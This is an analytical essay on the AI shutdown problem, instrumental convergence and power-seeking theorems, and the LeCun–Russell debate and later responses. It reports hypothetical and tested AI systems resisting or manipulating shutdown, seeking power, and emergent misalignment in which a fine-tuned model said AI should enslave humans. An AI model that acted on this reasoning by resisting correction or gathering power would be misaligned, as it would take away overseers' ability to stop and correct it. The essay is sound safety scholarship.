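Suppose the task is worth 10 points, there is an even chance that somebody will press the button, and the system would lose 1 point by blocking it. If shutting down earns 2 points, leaving the button alone yields 6 on average and blocking it yields 9, so the system blocks it. If shutting down earns 20, leaving the button alone yields 15 on average, but making sure that somebody presses it yields 20, which the system could do by, for example, doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved in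 general that the system has an incentive to prevent shutdown if the value of shutting down is too low, and to cause it if the value is too high.

At exactly 10 points the system gains nothing either way. That is better, but a system with nothing to gain from blocking the button also has nothing to gain from mending it, so it fails the condition about repairs. Soares and colleagues also did not think that adding penalties for deception would solve the problem, because a system that stands to gain from deceiving people would still search for deception that the penalty does not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, which left the problem "wide-open".

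The result shows that it is harder than it sounds to specify a system that wants to be switched off when we say so. But it concerns an idealised design, and nobody builds language models by writing down a score for every outcome, so it doesn't show that a trained system will block its switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different solution, making the system unsure what people want. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it does not know whether this action would be best.

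Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. A faultless human permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, while a fallible one makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
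| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a fallible human | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 7 − 10e |

Deferring to a faultless human is worth 3 more than acting, because it avoids the bad outcomes and keeps all the good ones. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a fully rational human is always at least as good as any other option, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

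With a fallible human, deferring beats acting only while 7 − 10e is greater than 4, that is, while e is below 0.3. This limit equals the chance that the action is bad because the gains and losses are equal. Under that condition, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it will stop deferring to anyone it expects to make more than one mistake in a hundred.

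Sometimes we want a machine that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a superintelligence might judge every adult to be in the toddler's position. The fixed error rate in the earlier example makes it somewhat too pessimistic, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as they do in the original model. Later work has kept the main lesson. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the earlier example shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

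The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would be. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had criticised reliance on uncertainty. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what produces that satisfaction, expecting to complain if anything goes wrong. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist when people tried to stop it drugging them. The mistake is in the rule by which the system learns from the facts, and the system is uncertain only about the facts.

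The off-switch game refines the earlier idea by identifying conditions under which uncertainty keeps the switch working, but it doesn't answer the drug example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

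### Thornley's theorems and the case against them

Thornley's 2024 paper drops the assumption that a system maximises an expected score and uses weaker conditions instead. Here, a system "prefers" one outcome to another if it would reliably choose it. By the first of the paper's three theorems, a system that meets these conditions and prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the system's preferences depend only on what happens afterwards, not on whether it has tampered with the button.

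The second theorem suggests that useful systems will usually have a preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose a system can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, then it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, and 4 in a short run to 3 in a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and Thornley shows that the system can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has something to gain by preventing or causing shutdown.

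According to the third theorem, the more patient a system is, the more it will give up to interfere with the shutdown button. A useful fact-finder should give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. But then it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A less patient system would give up less to interfere, but it would not be very useful.

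Developers could try to train a system never to tamper with its shutdown button. Thornley thinks this might help but could not give real assurance, because there are so many ways to tamper. Even after training against every known method, developers could not tell whether the system had learned to avoid tampering in general or only those methods. Langosco and colleagues similarly could not tell what their agent had learned to pursue until they moved the coin.

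Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the objection its strongest recent defence. He points out that fears of extinction depend on a narrower case than the one the theorems describe. The system must not only resist some shutdowns but keep resisting after people have asked it to stop, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence alone does not show that a system would do this. Staying on may help with one of its goals, but if it has other goals that a catastrophe would ruin, such as human welfare, those may count for more.

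Thorstad illustrates the gap in the first theorem with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing until he asks it not to. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has asked the system for anything. A request changes how the options compare, because it shows that people are alarmed, which is evidence that something is going badly wrong. A system that gives weight to human wishes also has a further reason to comply. Thorstad grants that his dog does not always do what he wants, but says that it will not eat him.

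Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any scoring rule that does perfectly in training. In a new situation that offers one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those rules favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that training also constrains behaviour in new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that systems generalise, but the system in the coin experiment generalised to the wrong aim.

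Thorstad's own argument has a gap in the same place. A warning counts as evidence only for a system that gives some weight to what people want. A system that aims only at paperclips would learn from the warning that people are upset, which is relevant to its aim only as a sign that they may interfere. Even a system that does give weight to human wishes might put the warning down to human error, as the robot does once e passes 0.3. Thorstad recognises that advocates could assume systems of this kind and asks them to state and defend the assumption. That is a fair demand, and MIRI tries to meet it in premise 3. Whether a system would resist therefore depends largely on what training has made it aim at, which proofs about shutdown buttons cannot determine.

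Experiments might help test this objection. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that some leading models resisted shutdown in artificial settings in tests in 2025 and 2026. Thorstad cites some evidence for another explanation, that the models were merely following conflicting instructions. Better evidence of resistance would come from systems that kept going when the order to stop was unmistakable, the reason for it was clear and a great deal of harm depended on whether they stopped. If systems complied under those conditions, that would give the objection only limited support, because a system too weak to prevent its shutdown may comply for that reason alone.

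### Designing a system that does not resist

Thornley's 2025 proposal removes one of the conditions the later theorems depend on, that any lack of preference is fragile. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants systems to treat how long they run in the same way. They would have preferences between runs of equal length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad either became.

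Thornley proves that this, together with some further conditions, makes a system act as though it were certain that it could not affect when people shut it down. It would therefore have no reason to use resources to stay in operation. The idea is attractive because it should work even for a system with the wrong goals. A paperclip maximiser built this way would make as many paperclips as it could in whatever time it had, but it would let people stop it. Thornley calls the idea a "third line of defence" in case developers fail both to align a system fully and to train it to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

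Cullen and colleagues tested the training method on small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent earns less if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and it cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random between short and long runs and then collect what it can. On grids not used in training, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality between run lengths, where 1 is an even split. They also collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available in the time they had chosen than conventionally trained agents did. A language model choosing from five written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and made the best choice for its run length every time. These are toy problems, but the results show that developers can train the pattern of choices that Thornley describes and that it carries over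 to some new cases.

Thorstad objects that such systems give up too much. An agent like this presses the delay button half the time even if a longer run would let it collect vastly more coins. He compares it to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying affects whether he goes. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. An agent that reliably chose the longer run would have a preference about when it stops, and they think such agents are liable to resist shutdown. They therefore accept the loss deliberately, which leaves open whether the protection against resistance is worth it.

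*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that it does useful work as a means to that end. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might deliberately behave badly to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem, and trying to get switched off is at least a less alarming way for a system to fail.

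### Whether people could afford to stop it

Each of these designs has drawbacks, and the people who would bear them may decide not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot made more uncertain than the facts warrant defers more readily but is worth less to its owner, and that it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. Thornley warns that if developers must choose between systems that are easy to shut down and systems that are useful, some will choose the useful ones.

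The same pressure affects whether people use a switch that already exists. Suppose an AI system schedules a country's electricity supply and a warning light comes on. Stopping the system means blackouts today, while leaving it on means a risk the engineers cannot quantify, and last month's warning was a false alarm. People may leave the system running even if it does not resist. Butler's treatise described this dependence, but the Erewhonians still gave up their machines, so dependence makes stopping difficult but not impossible.

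To show that people would not accept the losses from switching a system off, a critic needs to know what else would stop with it, how quickly something could replace it, and whether the people who would bear the losses are the ones who decide. An objector can reply that operators should keep a fallback and rehearse using it, as hospitals do with their generators. A successful rehearsal would be good evidence that people could manage without the system, but operators would have to repeat it as people rely on the system for more. A fallback also costs money, and a competitor might choose not to keep one.

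The objection therefore holds as long as people can see the need for the switch, reach it and bear the losses from using it. These conditions are met for MuZero and probably for many more capable systems. For a superintelligence, someone who relies on the switch has to explain why people would notice the danger in time, why the system would not stop them, and why they would accept the losses. A critic of the objection needs evidence that at least one of these conditions would fail. High intelligence alone is not enough evidence, because the coffee argument also assumes that the machine is pursuing a goal.

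## The objection that an AI would have no wish to take over

Samuel's denial that machines have a will survives in a more careful version. People who hold it accept that a machine may be very clever and hard to switch off, but ask why it would want to be in charge of anything. Some say that people want power because evolution made them want it, so a mind that engineers built would not. Others say that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it. It is hard to hold both views fully, because the first implies that intelligence can serve any goal and the second that enough intelligence changes the goal. They also need different replies.

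### Whether the desire for power comes from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, blames the fear of a robot takeover on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to a "Nietzschean will to power" than to science. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, give the fullest version of the argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence does not produce an urge to dominate "any more than horns do". We tend to link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun think dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI systems did not evolve by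 natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.

This is a good answer to Turing, who in 1951 inferred that machines would take control simply from their greater ability. It doesn't answer an argument published eleven years before the article. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal-seeking system will have some tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he told the conference where he presented the paper that even a chess robot could be harmful and would resist being turned off.

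Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains how a goal can give an AI reasons to protect itself and gain resources without any instinct to do so. A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If more resources would improve its chess, it has a reason to get them. It also has a reason to copy itself, improve its algorithms, and resist any change of goal that would lead it to play less chess. Omohundro says that the same logic applies to companies, committees and bacteria, and fails only for unusual goals, such as turning oneself off.

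Omohundro had expected audiences to start discussing how to design such systems safely. Instead, some people stood up red in the face and shouted, and others told him that the argument "only applies to evolved systems". Zador and LeCun's article repeats the objection about evolution without addressing the reply. Omohundro did not think the problem was hopeless. He had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard, though he had seen evidence that simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

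In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into the two theses that premises 3 and 4 rely on. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help with most goals, and his list includes survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

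The orthogonality thesis is aimed at people who expect a clever machine to be good. Zador and LeCun accept something close to it when they write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Their disagreement with Bostrom is about instrumental convergence.

### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that people worry about AI because they think power and survival help with almost any goal, not because they assume AI will have instincts. Olds had never seen LeCun address this reasoning.

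Stuart Russell then described a toy problem. An agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun made five points. First, the robot's goal of self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. Third, they would have to be incompetent to leave no way to add safeguards later. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus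 can kill a far more intelligent person. Fifth, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

This objection differed from the one in the article. LeCun now granted that a machine could acquire a reason to protect itself without evolving, but argued that competent designers would deal with it. This refines the objection, but it also gives up the claim that such behaviour comes only from evolution.

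Zador doubted that switching off the human was the best plan, because a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that pressing the button was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he hoped to avoid. Russell was right on both counts, but Zador's point about retaliation is fair, since seizing power in the real world carries risks that a toy problem can leave out.

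LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why people would build machines that were not aligned with their values. Russell said that they do so "all the time", and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he considered an ordinary correction. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions are accurate, since the company chose a bad objective and later changed it, but the example doesn't show whether a company could still make the change if the system could resist.

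LeCun expected machines to be much easier to control than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, and he said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. LeCun also pointed out that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Developers have since built agents that take a goal in words, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan, so this point is no longer very reassuring.

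Towards the end, LeCun suggested the two sides might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they perhaps disagreed about the risk of "inadvertently producing" systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, with badly designed objectives that somehow could not be changed. The exchange ended with Bengio's reply that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves people little time to react.

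LeCun's "somehow" leaves out the most important part of the disagreement, which is why an objective might become unmodifiable. Omohundro had argued that this could happen because a system will usually achieve less of its present goal if people change that goal. Bengio came close to this point when he suggested that a superhuman system might foil attempts to set its objectives, but LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set them. Neither asked why those systems would be any easier to correct.

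### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell showed that one goal in one toy world leads to self-protection, and Zador replied that such cases were rare. Alexander Turner, then studying power-seeking at Oregon State University, later wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that he did not think people had significantly changed their minds, and that "confusion hangs thick in the air". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a way to count such cases.

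Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a hub, from which it can enter one of three other end states. It cares only about where it ends up. We draw the values it places on the four end states independently from one distribution in which ties have zero probability. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best a quarter of the time and going to the hub is best three quarters of the time. The agent has no survival instinct, but it usually avoids shutdown because shutdown would rule out three of the four end states.

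We can reach the same fraction without any probabilities. If the four end states have any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to arrange them, and shutdown gets the 10 in only 6. Turner and colleagues count arrangements like these in a much wider class of environments. Under certain conditions on the environment, if the options one action leaves open include a copy of everything the other does, with only the states renamed, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This holds whatever values we start with.

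"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In the small example, if the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 at shutdown and 3/4 at the hub, because the agent at the hub can pick the best of three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues also apply their result to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if he moves left. Death leads to a single final screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals based on long-run average reward, even though hardly any of those goals relate to the game's usual score. This is a strong reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun, since the preference for survival comes from the layout of the environment and not from projecting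 human instincts onto the machine.

The theorem is about agents that choose perfectly in simplified worlds. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many imperfect ways of making decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. The coin experiment showed that this condition can fail, because the system ran past the coin. A system that has learned some other goal might still seek power, but predicting that requires knowing something about how training selects goals.

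### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

The three-in-four result describes a proportion of possible goals. Using it to predict how real systems will behave requires assuming that developers are about as likely to end up with any one arrangement of values as with any other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

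Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point with an example in which he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rather rob her, but this doesn't show that Thorstad was lucky not to be that man, because his upbringing made the swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible sets of values that would lead him to commit a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a system that developers have trained to accept shutdown.

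Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the choice. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had seven end states and the hub still had three, Dreamland would be best in seven cases out of ten. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix, or they would see that its states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but points out that anyone who gives it can no longer argue from the number of states.

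I think this defeats the counting argument as a forecast, but it leaves Russell's coffee robot untouched.

A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee gains nothing from being switched off before it has delivered the coffee, whatever names we give to the ways of switching it off. The case for instrumental convergence is therefore stronger when it assumes a particular kind of goal than when it assumes we know nothing about the AI's goals.

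Thorstad argues that an agent's other goals may count for more than gaining power, just as they may count for more than avoiding shutdown. He would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Likewise, an agent might pursue some power, but not so much that humanity permanently loses its own. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

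Gallow makes a different argument in *Instrumental Divergence*. He mentions the worry that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside and grants that an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires drawn at random. Even then, he finds only three general biases. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more options later.

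Gallow argues that a bias towards choices that open up more later choices differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible later choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also finds no general bias towards gathering resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

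Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, Omohundro's explanation of why a system would resist correction needs further support, such as evidence that real systems try to protect their goals.

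Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is roughly such a position, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

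Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts on survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself, so being dead and sitting idle are different outcomes even if the rest of the world turns out the same. No option then contains everything that another offers. Tarsney's description suits an agent that cares only about results, such as the number of paperclips in the world.

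Tarsney also proves a limit on his own side's argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better on the first path, where it is certain to avoid it, than on the second, where its chance of doing so is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better on the second path, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So if we do not know the agent's goals, neither path gives it more power in a sense that would predict its choice.

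The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty could satisfy nearly any goal, so most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about systems that share the world with many strong rivals. This supports Zador's remark about retaliation when it is applied to systems that people could defeat, but not when it is applied to the superintelligence in premise 6.

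One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. One agent's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney also says he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

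Plato's Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some people expect the same of a superintelligence. The strongest case for this view starts from moral progress. People who reasoned carefully about slavery came to condemn it, often against their own interests, and a mind that reasoned far better might correct moral errors we have not noticed. It also seems odd that a mind could surpass every physicist and historian but never grasp that killing people for their atoms is wrong.

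The argument usually relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If realism is false, there may be no moral truth for a superintelligence to discover, and reflection could lead it anywhere its starting values allowed. If realism is true, the argument still depends on three claims: that the machine would discover the moral truth, that the discovery would move it to act, and that the right action would leave people in control.

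The step from knowing that something is wrong to caring about it causes the most trouble. People seem able to do the first without the second. A con artist may understand honesty better than his victims do, since his living depends on exploiting it. Some philosophers, known as motivational internalists, reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some pull against doing it, so the con artist does not fully mean it when he calls fraud wrong. But this does not make a machine any safer. A system might predict every human moral verdict and feel no pull at all. An internalist would say that it made no moral judgements of its own, but it could still act against the verdicts it predicted. Even if a system did feel a pull, the pull could be weak, and people often act against theirs.

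Kantians argue that acting wrongly is irrational, so a fully rational agent would be moral. The orthogonality thesis can allow for this. Tarsney explains the thesis in terms of skill at reasoning from ends to means, and says that training a system to be very good at this does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. Such a system might plan extremely well but lack the further kind of rationality that Kant had in mind. To reassure anyone, a Kantian would have to show that a system cannot have the planning ability without this further rationality.

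Even a mind moved by moral truth might not leave people in charge. Thorstad mentions the suggestion that posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous than us, which some take as a reason to doubt that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. A superintelligence that agreed might conclude that it ought to replace us. Moral conviction could also make a system harder to correct. In an online discussion of the timing paper, a co-author remarks that an agent that believes an act is wrong might have a reason to avoid changes to its goals that would later lead it to commit that act. A benevolent machine could therefore resist its operators for the same reason a conscientious official refuses an order, and people would then not be in control, even if the outcome was good for them.

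The orthogonality thesis is only that a mind can be intelligent without being benevolent. This refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence, but the two might still go together in most minds that people are likely to build.

### What goals training produces

Thorstad has a version of the second objection that does not depend on moral realism. Modern systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people consider right and wrong. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. GPT-4o refused and said its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

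This is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction. Many older examples of machines with the wrong goals involved systems that understood almost nothing. In one example Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such mistakes become rarer and smaller, as they do in people, as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

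But what a system says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do when it has the means and something to gain. The con artist, for example, would pass Thorstad's test. A better argument for his view is that developers not only give a system knowledge of morality but also reward it for acting on that knowledge. People who count arrangements of random values leave out the effect of those rewards.

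Rewarding good behaviour does not tell us how a model will generalise from it. In a 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers did not find this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The result counts against the view that training produces a random goal, since the model's behaviour followed a pattern that people would recognise as villainous, and also against the view that a model learns only what it is trained to do, since nobody had trained it to say anything about enslaving humans. The model still knew right from wrong, but that knowledge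 did not prevent the change.

The practical claim requires an AI system's goals to be wrong in a particular way. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The dangerous systems are those that give far too little weight to people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighs that loss. LeCun's reply about Russell's coffee robot suggests a further condition, since a goal that is soon finished gives a system less reason to gather power than one that never ends. MIRI expects current training methods to produce dangerous goals, for the reasons behind premises 2 and 3. Thorstad replies that no known example of a goal generalising badly comes close to what this argument requires.

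They also disagree about who has to prove what. Thorstad says that such a strong claim needs an equally strong argument, especially when governments base policy on it. Tarsney, who is unsure how hard alignment will be, says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". Two people could therefore agree on what the experiments show about training and still disagree about whether to build the next system.

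## The objection that such AI is impossible or far away

The effect of training on a system's goals matters for human control only if somebody builds a system powerful enough to act on those goals. Some critics say nobody will, or not for a very long time. They may be right, but that would not show that anyone could control a superintelligence. If an inspector warns that nobody could put out a fire on a planned oil rig, the inspector is not wrong just because the company never builds the rig.

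People offer this objection as a refutation because "AGI cannot be controlled" has two readings. It can mean that people will be unable to control a superintelligence if someone builds one. It can also be a prediction that people will lose control, which is the conclusion of MIRI's argument. The prediction depends on premise 1, that someone will build a superintelligence if the work continues, so refuting premise 1 defeats the prediction without addressing off switches or goals. If such AI is merely far off, premise 7 fails instead, because there is time to solve the problems. Neither result affects the first reading.

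Writers on the subject often shift from one reading to the other. In an article for American Greatness, which HotAir reposted as *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* (2026), Jordan Schachtel contrasts believers in "unproven theory" with people who accept reality. Schachtel then concedes that developers must test AI systems, and sometimes restrict them, if engineers "aren't confident about their controls", a problem that remains even though superintelligence does not exist.

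### What Dreyfus said digital computers could not do

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's report for the RAND Corporation, compared such promises with the results and found early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus even traced the machine proof about isosceles triangles, which Good admired, back to Pappus in about AD 300. (Good's point survives this, since the programmers had not put the proof in.)

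Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could manage rote association, such as looking up words in a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses or checkers. They would get only a little way with complex formal problems, including chess, Go and harder theorem-proving. For the fourth area, which included riddles, translating between natural languages and recognizing varied or distorted patterns, his table lists the suitable kind of program as "None".

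Dreyfus argued that computers, unlike people, do not tolerate ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. A program that had to settle each meaning before moving on would go in circles. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that further progress would need a different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

Digital computers have since done everything on his list. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat a leading Go professional in 2016. Language models translate, answer riddles and read bad handwriting. A language model avoids the circle by adjusting its representation of each word many times using the words before it, so it doesn't have to settle any one word's meaning first.

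The first setback came within two years, when Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts that a newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That was fair, but he had also used the fact to locate a limit on what computers could do. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant advance. If it did, Dreyfus's way of finding limits was unreliable, and if it did not, the limit was beyond most human players. Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the weak ones of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might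 do.

Dreyfus was right about something important, though, when he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network well, even one that runs on ordinary digital hardware. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI, one that manipulated symbols and one that simulated neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence. The systems that crossed Dreyfus's boundary came mostly from the second school.

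### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted version of this objection comes from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when Splinter interviewed him in 2015 for *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet.

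Ng's reasons were technical. Translation systems had read far more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He also said in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that nearly all the value of deep learning came from examples that people had labelled, and that labelled data was limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said nobody could predict when it would come. It came within a few years, with language models that learn mostly from unlabelled text and now translate ordinary documents about as well as professionals do. These models still need vastly more text than a person reads, so the difference Ng noticed between how people and machines learn remains, but it did not delay this progress for centuries.

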